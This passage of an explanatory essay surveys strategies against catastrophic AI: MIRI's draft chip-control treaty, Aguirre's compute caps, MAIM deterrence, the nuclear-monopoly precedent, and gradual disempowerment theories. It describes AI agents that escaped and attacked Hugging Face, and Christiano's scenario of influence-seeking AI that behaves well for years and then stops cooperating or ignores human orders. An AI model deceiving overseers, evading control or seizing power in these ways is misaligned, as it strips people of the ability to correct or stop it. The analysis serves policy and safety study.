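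Companies could narrow that gap by publishing more. Cunningham and colleagues most want to know how fast software efficiency is growing inside the companies, how they divide their research budgets between people and computing, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring such reports.

Crossing the threshold would not by itself stop people from changing course, so it need not coincide with Kokotajlo's point of no return. A company could still move AI researchers from improving AI to other work, such as safety. In the model Li and colleagues use, permanently moving half of them would lengthen an explosion from about 17 months to 44 but not prevent it. Preventing it would require moving a growing share of them, reaching 47% when AI software was ten times as good as today and 85% when it was a thousand times as good. Few companies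 would do that voluntarily while rivals carried on, and even if one did, safety research might not keep up.

People would probably recognise a turning point only afterwards, unless progress came in small steps and companies reported it promptly. Anyone who acted sooner would risk responding to a false alarm. Cunningham and colleagues describe how AI could cause a growth spurt by rapidly improving one part of the training process until it reached a natural limit. For example, if a program already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, research can at most double that efficiency. For the first few months, such a spurt could look like the start of an explosion.

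## Stopping development beforehand through chips, treaties or threats

A government that halted AI development early would not have to distinguish an intelligence explosion from a temporary spurt in progress. Its opponents would be companies, smugglers and other governments, so it would not have to outwit a superintelligence. Most proposals for an early halt rely on controlling the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI, which are much easier to count and lock up than ideas or software.

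### Why chips are a choke point

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, and TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced processors they contain. TSMC prints the circuits with extreme-ultraviolet machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Two or three firms dominate the fast memory that sits beside the processor. These figures come from MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which also notes that China has an emerging supply chain of its own.

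Large collections of chips are hard to hide. The H100, a 2022 Nvidia chip used as a standard unit in these proposals, draws up to 700 watts. A data centre with 100,000 of them needs about 70 megawatts before cooling, and intelligence agencies can find it from its size and electricity use. MIRI thinks they could probably also find one with 10,000 chips. It is unclear whether they could find one with 1,000, and finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Sixteen H100s use about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a fast home charger for an electric car.

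In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre compares large amounts of computing power to enriched uranium, since both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce. He thinks chips are easier to control than uranium because manufacturers can build locks into them.

### The halt agreement

Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI wrote their agreement as a complete draft treaty. A shorter version is in the 2026 conference proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). They measure training in FLOP, the number of individual arithmetic operations it takes, and propose these limits:

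- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. This is strict, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as much.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer has to submit its code and data in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list.
- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no permission.
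- Nobody may give an existing model more than 10²³ FLOP of further training.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they use computing power as a stand-in.

The limits are useful only if nobody can train a large model in secret. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to move every group of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into registered facilities. It would then have to update its register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Under optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s running at full capacity would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

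Inspectors would also have to know what the registered chips were doing. They could install cameras, measure power use and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether it matched. Training requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables could make training impractical while still letting a company serve customers. If inspectors could not verify what a facility was doing, its operators would have to switch the chips off.

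The treaty would also restrict research, because better methods let a developer do more with the same chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. Governments could interview many of them and protect whistleblowers. But a few people developing a different kind of AI on ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

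The United States and China would initially make up the Executive Council, which governs the treaty, and each would have a veto. A country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of a council decision, but either power could veto an inspection of its own sites. The other would then have to rely on its spies and on the treaty's last resort, which the draft calls protective actions. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. Countries would normally try sanctions and diplomacy first, and all members would promise not to retaliate against a measured strike.

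Who joins a pause matters as much as how it is enforced. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without stopping anyone else, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

The plan is also easier to carry out before AI can do much AI research. Scher and colleagues concentrated on training because, they wrote in 2025, it wasn't obvious that just running existing models could do much to advance superintelligence. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude now leads about a quarter of the company's AI research, so a treaty signed today might also have to control what companies do with finished models, which Scher and colleagues say would require more invasive inspections.

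### Aguirre's caps

Aguirre would allow much larger models than MIRI would. He proposes that governments cap the total computation behind any AI output at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit for training and more than any model had used when he wrote in March 2025. He also proposes a speed limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second on running a model, which he roughly equates to 100,000 H100s. Without a speed limit, a company could stay within the 10²⁷ FLOP cap and still run its model fast enough to do years of thinking in days.

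He wants the chips to help enforce both caps. Each chip would hold a secret key and could require permission to run. For instance, a company might buy a licence for a fixed number of operations and have to renew it before doing more. A chip could also connect only to chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. Officials could check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing its signed reply. If the reply arrives within ten milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,500 kilometres away, because the message and reply cannot travel faster than light.

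Aguirre thinks this would need only a handful of companies to cooperate and no intrusive surveillance. He thinks current chips already have the hardware for a first version. MIRI is less optimistic, because a government determined to cheat could probably get round the security of today's chips. It cites an estimate that mechanisms able to resist such a government would take two to five years to develop, and wants inspectors on site until then. The two positions are compatible if Aguirre has companies in mind and MIRI has governments, because a mechanism that stops a company from breaking the law may not stop a state that can take the chip apart in its own laboratory.

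The caps are meant to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. Aguirre doubts that they would stop a less powerful AGI from causing serious harm, unless the caps were set quite low. He would therefore make developers strictly liable for damage caused by systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous, and require licences for the most dangerous ones. He concedes that the caps will become harder to maintain as chips get cheaper and methods improve.

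### How quickly a fixed cap wears out

If developers find a way to train an equally capable model with a third of the computing power, a fixed cap allows three times as much effective training as before. When efficiency grows by a factor of *g* each year, the time until a cap allows ten times as much is:

years = log 10 / log *g*

Scher and colleagues use a factor of 3 for *g*, from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated it at about 6, and MIRI at about 16. The last column of the table applies the same growth to the treaty's limit of 16 unregistered H100s. Regulators would have to keep lowering that limit to maintain the same protection.

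| Efficiency gain per year | Tenfold effective increase | Thousandfold effective increase | Safe limit falls from 16 chips to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 6.3 years | 2.5 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 3.9 years | 1.5 years |
| 16 times | 0.8 years | 2.5 years | 1.0 years |

The thousandfold column corresponds to the gap between the two proposals. At the slowest rate, after about six years, a model trained within MIRI's cap would be as capable as one trained today at Aguirre's cap. The last column may show the more serious problem, because governments can watch data centres, but watching every powerful home computer would be much harder and more objectionable.

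These figures assume that research continues at its recent pace, but a halt would slow it somewhat. Researchers need chips to test new methods, and MIRI's treaty would ban much of the work. If the restrictions reduced the yearly gain to 1.5 times, a tenfold increase would take 5.7 years. But progress is not always steady. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, cut the computing power required by a factor of about seven. Another such discovery could use up about two years' worth of the safety margin at once, with little warning.

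### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on threats rather than a treaty. It assumes that no major power could tolerate a rival building a superintelligence, because the rival might dominate everyone if it kept control of the system and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Each power would therefore sabotage the other's project before it succeeded, and each would hold back because it expected to be sabotaged. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that is supposed to deter nuclear war.

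Suppose the United States tried to build superintelligence. China might recruit an insider to corrupt the training run, or attack the data centre's computers. If that failed, it could bomb the building. The United States could do the same to China. Each country would act if the other tried to get far ahead, especially by letting AI systems design their successors with little human oversight.

The strategy includes measures to keep such a conflict from escalating. Governments would make clear in advance which steps they might take and in what order, and which kinds of project they would tolerate. They would build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and use AI to help with inspections.

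Many critics doubt that a government would know when to act. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that the necessary observation is harder than MAIM's supporters acknowledge. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point also questions whether rivals could identify the critical threshold beforehand. Satellite photographs of a data centre can't show whether the AI inside is answering customers or designing its successor.

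Even fairly good spies would often raise false alarms. Suppose that 10 of a rival's 200 large projects are attempts to build superintelligence, and that spies recognise 90% of these attempts but also mistake 10% of the ordinary projects for them. The spies would report 9 real attempts and 19 ordinary projects. If a government attacked every project they reported, about two-thirds of its targets would be ordinary projects.

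The threat also has to be believable. As *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* points out, each power must be confident that the other takes superintelligence seriously, will attack, and will either succeed or start a total war. North Korea correctly bet that nobody would do enough to stop it from building nuclear weapons. Developers keep backups, so sabotage may delay a project by only a few months. If each attack delayed the rival by three months, holding it back for two years would take eight successful attacks, and its defences would presumably improve after each one.

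MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, which gives its author's own view, agrees that states won't accept unrestricted AI development by their rivals. But it finds the red lines unclear and doubts that sabotage can prevent a rival from making progress. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* adds that a state may not know who attacked it or how its rival will retaliate. The attack on Hugging Face makes the worry about identifying an attacker more concrete, since even OpenAI took a week to trace it to its own agents. If those agents had broken into a Chinese data centre instead, China would have had good reason to suspect deliberate American sabotage.

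Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that governments will understand the danger. If a state let AI systems improve themselves with minimal oversight, even its allies would be alarmed, because they too could suffer if it lost control of those systems. This is a good answer to the claim that states would not care enough to act, but it doesn't establish when they should act.

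Deterrence can work without perfect information, since a government may hold back because it can't rule out an attack. But uncertainty can also cause attacks. A state that doesn't know exactly what its rival will tolerate may provoke an attack by accident, and a state that suspects it is already too late has little reason to wait for better evidence before attacking.

### The nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949

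The United States once had both a lead in a decisive technology and a choke point on its key material. After 1945 it alone had atomic bombs, and since 1944 it and Britain had been buying up high-grade uranium ore, mainly from the Belgian Congo. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to build a bomb, but it built one in four.

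In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan at the United Nations to control atomic energy permanently. An international authority would own or manage the world's uranium mines and dangerous nuclear plants, and inspect all other nuclear activity. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working.

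The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not give up its veto. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it.

The uranium choke point failed too. The Soviet Union mined uranium in Central Asia, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs supplied the design of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists exploded a close copy on 29 August 1949, and American aircraft detected the fallout within days. A CIA memorandum of 20 September still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb. Critics of MAIM can cite this as a strong example of how badly a government can misjudge a rival's progress.

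Even while it lasted, the monopoly did not give the United States control over the Soviet Union. The Americans had only nine bombs in mid-1946, never used them to preserve their lead, and had no acceptable way to make it permanent.

A halt on superintelligence would be easier than the Baruch Plan in some respects. Many countries have uranium deposits, but only ASML makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. Nobody has a superintelligence yet, so no country would have to disarm while its rival watched. MIRI's draft treaty also avoids the dispute over the veto by letting both powers keep one. This means the treaty's institutions can't act against either power, so the draft relies instead on each country's right to use force.

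In other respects, AI development would be harder to halt than nuclear weapons development. A bomb needs a minimum amount of uranium or plutonium, but the computing power needed for a given level of AI keeps falling. Chips also have many profitable uses. And someone who steals an AI model has a working copy, whereas someone who steals a bomb design must still build a factory.

Nuclear weapons and AI also require different standards of success. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 has 191 members, and experts generally credit it with limiting the number of nuclear states, although India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea built bombs. The world has so far survived those exceptions. MIRI believes that a single superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone, so by its reasoning an AI treaty with the same record would be a complete failure.

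The comparison depends most on what the governments believe. Soviet leaders thought that having a bomb would make their country safer. MIRI expects American and Chinese leaders to agree to a halt once they understand that a superintelligence would threaten them both, whoever built it. If the leaders expect to control it, the situation will be much closer to that of 1946.

### Calls for a slowdown in 2026

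MIRI acknowledges that no government yet has the political will for its treaty. There is more support outside government. By late 2025, tens of thousands of people had signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it would be safe and the public strongly supported it.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed only to the first proposal. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", the news agency ANI reported. A letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" also called for a coordinated slowdown.

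Outside evaluators could make an agreement between companies easier to check. But Anthropic and OpenAI gave such evaluators access without having to accept a limit on computing power.

On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), they will largely supervise themselves. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The same week, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

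After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China calls the latter the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The next exchange was due by November. As announced, neither the agreement nor the dialogue limits how much computing power anyone may use.

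The incident channel is still useful progress by MIRI's standards. MIRI wants to build up to its treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, and it lists hotlines between American and Chinese officials among the immediate steps. A hotline could also make MAIM less dangerous, since a government whose AI agents had escaped could tell its rival before the rival mistook them for an attack. Counting and registering chips would be a much bigger step, because both countries would have to reveal things they now keep secret.

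### Keeping a halt in place

Signing a treaty would be a single event, but officials would have to work continuously to keep the halt effective. They would need to lower the limits as methods improved, track new chips from the factory, and decide which research was safe to allow. MIRI's draft lets the head of the treaty's technical body immediately tighten some limits for 30 days if waiting would be dangerous. After that, either the United States or China could veto the change.

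They would also have to be ready for a country that stopped pretending to comply. If 16 H100s take two years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a data centre with 100,000 would take less than three hours under the same assumptions. A government that expelled its inspectors could break the limit the same day and use a hundred times as much computing power in under two weeks. The draft requires a year's notice of withdrawal and the surrender of large chip clusters, but a government that had decided to race might ignore both rules.

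Destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them would leave much more time to respond, perhaps a decade or more. MIRI decided against it because people would lose the benefits of existing AI. Another option in its draft is for the United States and China to install kill switches in each other's data centres, so that either could permanently shut down the other's chips. This would deter cheating, but in a crisis each government might fear that the other would press the switch first.

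With a 2% chance of collapse each year, a halt would have about a one in three chance of collapsing within 20 years. It could still be far better than no halt, because it would probably give researchers two decades to work on alignment.

People therefore have to maintain a halt continuously, and control of the chip supply chain makes that feasible. MIRI would end the halt only after alignment researchers had built a record of success over years and experts agreed that their methods would work on a superintelligence. Somebody would then have to judge whether this evidence was sufficient, and the first system built after they approved it would still be a first critical try.

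## Theories in which control is lost gradually

MIRI's halt would stop companies from building a superintelligence, but people would keep the AI they already have. Some researchers think humanity could also lose control of its future gradually through more ordinary AI, without any system trying to take over. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes risks that come from how AI fits into an economy or a political system, even if no single AI behaves badly. In such a case, a kill switch would have no obvious target, and a regulator who inspected each system separately might find nothing wrong.

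### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, contrasts two routes to an existential catastrophe, by which she means human extinction or a permanent decline in humanity's potential. Under the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligence causes the catastrophe in one abrupt event. Kasirzadeh quotes Toby Ord, who holds that an existential catastrophe must by its nature be "the decisive moment of human history". Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

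Her method is systems analysis, which traces how a disturbance in one part of a network affects the rest. The disturbance might be a software bug in one AI model that causes failures in whatever depends on that model. The effects grow if other systems build on the faulty output, or if they feed back and worsen the original fault. Eventually the whole network may cross a threshold and change abruptly. Electricity grids sometimes fail in this way, when the loss of one power station overloads others and blacks out a region.

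Kasirzadeh applies this to the economy, politics and the armed forces. For example, a government might use AI to watch its citizens more closely. If they resist, it might respond with more surveillance, and each round would weaken democratic institutions a little further.

| | Decisive risk | Accumulative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One misaligned superintelligence | Many AI systems, each causing local harm |
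| How it spreads | Quickly, through almost every part of society | Through particular sectors, which then affect one another |
| Society's ability to correct it | The AI overwhelms it | It wears away over time |
| Oversight Kasirzadeh proposes | Central control, similar to nuclear non-proliferation | Many bodies that watch different sectors and share data |

She sets her main scenario in 2040. Convincing fakes have made public debate almost impossible, and criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power and communications systems. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Rival American and Chinese blocs have split the world economy. People who know that AI is watching them have become reluctant to criticise their governments.

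Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people distrustful of one another, which makes it harder to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communications start to fail under the unusual conditions. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

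Engineers can usually repair the damage from a blackout because telephones still work, suppliers still accept payment and the neighbouring region has spare electricity. In Kasirzadeh's scenario these systems also fail, so the damage may become permanent.

The scenario doesn't isolate the effect of lost resilience very well. Kasirzadeh says that a modest disturbance could make a fragile society collapse, but a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy one. It is also unclear why the collapse would be permanent, since people have rebuilt after earlier civilisations fell. She replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, and notes how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But the world recovered from COVID-19, so the pandemic is better evidence that shocks spread than that they are irreversible. Grey and Segerie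 cite a 2020 analysis that found an irrecoverable collapse possible but extremely unlikely.

### How a survivable shock becomes ruinous

A toy example makes the effect of lost resilience easier to see. Suppose a society can absorb shocks of up to 100 units and loses 4 units of that capacity every year. These numbers are purely illustrative. After *t* years:

capacity = 100 − 4*t*

In year 5 the society can absorb 80 units, so a shock of 60 does no lasting harm. In year 10 it can absorb exactly 60, so it just survives the same shock. In year 11 it can absorb only 56, and the shock ruins it.

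The society lost 4 units in year 10, as it had in each of the previous nine years, so nothing that year signalled the change. Surviving a shock of 60 in year 5 could even mislead people into thinking they could always survive one that size, although their margin had already fallen from 40 units to 20.

If people had restored 10 units in any of the first ten years, capacity in year 11 would have been 66 and the society would have survived. But by year 13 capacity would have fallen to 58, so the society would have needed another repair.

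The timing of repairs matters more if damage causes further damage, as Kasirzadeh expects. Suppose existing damage grows by 10% a year, on top of the 4 new units each year. The shock of 60 would then become ruinous in year 8. A repair of 10 units in year 2 would have left the society about 18 units stronger by then, while the same repair in year 7 would have added only 11.

Nobody can yet measure a real society's capacity like this. Kasirzadeh says researchers still need better ways to tell when disruptions become dangerous and to calculate how small risks combine. She suggests testing her hypothesis with computer simulations. Until someone does, the example shows only that gradual damage can have a sudden effect, not whether AI is doing such damage.

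### When institutions no longer need people

Humanity could also lose control without a collapse. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, start from the observation that societies have always needed human beings to run them. Their argument has six steps:

1. The economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because these systems depend on human work and thought.
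3. If AI takes over the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Some existing incentives already reward outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may follow those incentives more effectively than people do.
5. The economy, culture and the state affect one another, so trouble in one makes the others worse.
6. If they all drift away from what people want, people may eventually be unable to "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

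Companies have to pay workers, who influence what other companies produce by spending their wages. If AI does the work more cheaply, people lose their wages and this influence. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces this process to the point where people without jobs cannot afford what they need to survive.

Culture has depended on people to create ideas and pass them on, so an idea that badly harmed everyone who held it would have had trouble spreading. AI can produce and promote material much faster than people can, and can exploit human weaknesses while doing so.

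The state needs people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Suppose a government gets $80 of every $100 in revenue from taxes on people's work. A general strike would quickly cause a financial emergency. If AI companies paid $90 of every $100, the same strike would threaten at most a tenth of the government's income. Automated police and soldiers would also obey an order to fire on the strikers. Citizens might still have the vote, but the government could ignore them at much less risk to itself.

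States that live on oil provide some evidence for this. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments with large oil revenues neglect their citizens because they don't depend on them. It gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and claims that most of their people live in abject poverty. That is plainly wrong about Saudi Arabia, where the government has spent a great deal of oil money on public jobs and subsidies. A better reading is that Saudi citizens have received money but little political power. Norway also earns a lot from oil, but it was a stable democracy before it found any. Its government also still needs Norwegian workers and soldiers, and no country has yet tried to do without both.

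People normally use one of these systems to correct another. Workers who lose their jobs can vote for a government that taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. But their living would then depend entirely on the state, so Kulveit and colleagues warn that this remedy may only move the problem from the economy to the state. If the state later stopped responding to voters, they would have no wages to fall back on and could not threaten to strike. Owning shares in AI companies would leave people similarly dependent, because shares have value only while a government enforces the owners' rights. AI companies could also use their wealth to influence laws, and AI-written media could change what voters ask for.

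This argument can apply even if no AI is misaligned in the usual sense, because competition could push owners to replace more people with systems that do what they are asked. The result could be mild. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of influence shrinks though they may still live well, from absolute disempowerment, in which they may be unable to feed themselves. The step from relative to absolute disempowerment is the most speculative part of the argument, since a wealthy society could support its people very cheaply if anyone with power still wanted to.

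Paul Christiano had outlined much of this in 2019 in *What failure looks like*. He expected machine learning to make institutions much better at achieving what they can measure, so a police force might reduce reported crimes by suppressing complaints. Human reasoning would gradually lose its power to steer society, which he described as going out "with a whimper". He also described a more violent ending, in which AI systems that had learned to seek influence suddenly stopped cooperating.

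### Whether people would let it happen

In August 2026 Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objected that these theories leave out how societies respond to new technology. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, examines Kasirzadeh's and Kulveit's scenarios in particular. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Both scenarios extend present trends and treat technology as the main cause of social change.
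2. The feedback loops in them only make matters worse, and none slows the damage down.
3. In reality, people interpret what is happening to them, organise, and fight back, and their institutions differ from one country to the next.
4. These social mechanisms have repeatedly redirected new technologies.
5. A smooth slide into powerlessness is therefore unlikely, and the future will probably branch, reverse or break into open conflict.

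The third step depends on people acting on what they believe, whether or not it is true. If a bank's customers think it is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Beliefs about AI could likewise change what happens with it. Jedlička notes that English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and that farm labourers later attacked threshing machines. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. He adds that many of the workers AI threatens today are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the machine-breakers were.

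He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has a long history of protecting workers and might absorb job losses more easily than the United States, while the Chinese Communist Party has tighter control over how companies deploy AI. The global and permanent disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe would require all these different systems to fail.

Jedlička calls a strong enough reaction a "social singularity", the point at which people's expectation of a technological threshold, such as an intelligence explosion, becomes powerful enough to redirect AI development. A prediction of disaster could then prevent the disaster. The events of 2026 give this some support, since the Hugging Face attack prompted the AI Kill Switch Act, but a bill falls far short of redirecting the industry.

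Defenders of the gradual theories could reply that Jedlička overstates how passive the societies in these theories are. Kasirzadeh's graph of accumulative risk zigzags to allow for local recoveries, and her scenario includes protests, riots and wars. Resistance can also make things worse, as when citizens who object to surveillance provoke more of it.

They could also say that resistance has to be strong enough to matter. By Jedlička's own account, the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. In the toy example, if people repaired 3 units every year, capacity would still fall by 1 unit a year, and a shock of 60 would become ruinous in year 41 instead of year 11. The delay would be valuable, but the society would need a little more effort to escape the danger altogether.

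Kulveit and colleagues think an AI-enhanced security force could suppress protest. The machine-breakers lived in a country that needed its labourers, and revolutions have often succeeded because soldiers changed sides. If AI removes both advantages, past revolts are a poor guide to how a future one would end. But this argument applies only after the state has automated its security forces. People who object before then still have their bargaining power, and Jedlička gives good reasons to expect people to object that early.

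Christiano allowed that some countries might slow their adoption of AI, but he thought they would soon fall behind economically and militarily. If he is wrong and a country can keep people in important roles while remaining nearly as strong as its rivals, a worldwide loss of control is much less likely. Nobody has tested this, because no country has yet had the option of replacing most of its workforce. The gradual theories would also be stronger if they explained more fully why governments fail to act in time. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes short-sighted policy as one reason.

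Jedlička gives no probabilities. He concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted them, and that suppressing the unrest might strengthen the existing order. He also warns against assuming that societies will correct themselves because they usually have before. His critique makes a smooth and universal decline less plausible, but it leaves open whether people would win the conflicts he predicts.

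### How a gradual loss could end suddenly

A gradual loss of control can still end in a takeover. In Christiano's more violent ending, AI systems that seek influence behave well for years because being useful is the best way to gain more of it. Their incentives change once society depends on them so heavily that it could not recover if many failed together. He expects the breakdown to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when society is least able to recover. In a quieter version, generals give an order one day and the automated army ignores it.

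A commenter on his post complained that such accounts mislead readers into imagining a future without robot armies. The commenter argued that every effective army would be robotic by then, so AI systems with the wrong goals could seize control by force whenever people objected. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) compares the account by Kulveit and colleagues with an earlier account of AI takeover, in which AI systems might dominate people, undermine their ability to get what they want, or play the main part in deciding humanity's future. The last two outcomes could also result from a gradual loss of control.

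Some critics think the faster dangers are more likely. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that gradual scenarios are ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. It also asks why people couldn't deal with the problems as they arose, and argues that handing decisions to an aligned AI could be very good, given how flawed human decisions are. A commentary called *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai* agrees that other disasters could come sooner and more dramatically, but considers gradual disempowerment a major problem even for a world that has survived them.

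These theories also contain thresholds. In Kasirzadeh's definition, accumulated damage becomes a catastrophe only when a triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse. Kulveit and colleagues leave open whether tipping points exist. Someone who believes in decisive moments could therefore argue that these theories only move that moment to the end of a long decline.

The toy example shows why such a threshold would not be a very useful target for intervention, because its date depends on the size of the shock. The society can survive a shock of 80 until year 5, one of 60 until year 10 and one of 40 until year 15. Kokotajlo's point of no return similarly depends on the means people have of intervening. Preventing the shock in year 11 would be worthwhile, but it would leave the underlying weakness in place. A year later, capacity would be 52, and a smaller shock would be enough to overwhelm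 the society.

### Acting without an alarm

A kill switch might still stop an AI system from completing a takeover after a long decline in human control, but people would find it harder to use each year. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation can keep its legal authority and physical access to an AI system and still be unable to turn it off, because it no longer has a workable alternative. For example, if a hospital let AI schedule its surgeries for ten years, the director could still switch the system off, but nobody on the staff would know how to draw up the schedule.

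The hospital could keep the option open by maintaining a backup system, retaining some experienced schedulers and practising the changeover. Running without the AI for one day a month would also show whether the staff could still cope. This would protect only one hospital from one kind of dependence, and a competitor could save money by skipping the practice days. Other measures are similarly limited. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people are losing, limiting AI's influence where it becomes excessive, and strengthening people's influence. *Token Taxes* proposes that governments tax AI use before they lose their reason to care about citizens.

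If control is lost gradually, people have many chances to act, and missing one is rarely fatal. But each measure achieves less than a successful master switch would, and a society has to keep taking them for as long as the pressure lasts. Measures that protect only one part of society may also be undone by changes in another. If a country protected its elections but let AI companies take over its economy, the companies' money could undo that protection.

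The hardest part of a gradual loss of control may be the lack of a clear warning. Christiano doubts that most people will ever agree at any one moment that things have gone wrong, because some will be getting richer and experts will reasonably disagree about whether the changes are good or bad. He adds that people who are good at fixing small failures may never see a medium-sized one, which could have persuaded them to act on the larger danger.

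People could instead set an alarm themselves. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that would each watch one sector and pool their data, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. They might track what share of a government's revenue comes from human work, or how long a power company could operate without AI. In the toy example, a society that agreed to start major repairs when its capacity fell below 80 would begin in year 6, five years before a shock of 60 became ruinous. But nothing special would happen in year 6, and officials would have to persuade the public to pay for repairs because a measure they had chosen themselves had fallen from 80 to 76.

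## Probability models and surveys of many separate dangers

A measure that prevents one danger from AI may leave several others in place. Probability models can help estimate its value, which depends mainly on whether the dangers are separate or share a cause. Hardly anyone can justify the exact numbers in these models, so the models are better for comparing policies than for predicting the future.

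### One-time and continuing risks

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes step risks from state risks. People face a step risk once, while going through some transition, and a state risk for as long as they stay in some condition. Crossing a minefield is a step risk, and running across it twice as fast doesn't halve the danger. Living below an unstable hillside is a state risk, because every extra year is another chance of a landslide.

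A danger of 2% a year eventually becomes worse than a one-time danger of 20%. The chance of surviving the yearly danger for *t* years is 0.98^*t*, which falls to 80%, the same as for the one-time danger, after about 11 years and to 36% after 50 years.

Yudkowsky's first critical try is a step risk. The danger Nielsen worries about, that AI will make weapons of mass killing easier to build, is closer to a state risk, since somebody could build one in any year. A single successful act helps much less against a danger like that unless its effect lasts. If one act removed the 2% annual danger completely for ten of the 50 years, the chance of survival would rise only from 36% to 45%.

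A halt on AI development could reduce the risk from AI, but it would also leave humanity exposed to other dangers for longer. Suppose that building a superintelligence today would carry a 20% risk, and that each year of preparation would remove a tenth of the remaining risk. Suppose also that other dangers, such as nuclear war, add a 0.5% risk each year until a well-behaved superintelligence ends them. Waiting 15 years would then raise the overall chance of survival from 80% to 89%. Waiting 50 years would lower it to 78%, slightly worse than not waiting. If the other dangers were greater, the best wait would be shorter.

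### Many paths to the same disaster

Engineers often study accidents with a fault tree. They start from the accident and work backwards, asking which events could cause it alone and which only in combination. Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum (2016) and Kaj Sotala (2018) took a similar approach to AI catastrophe, treating it as something that could happen in any of several ways.

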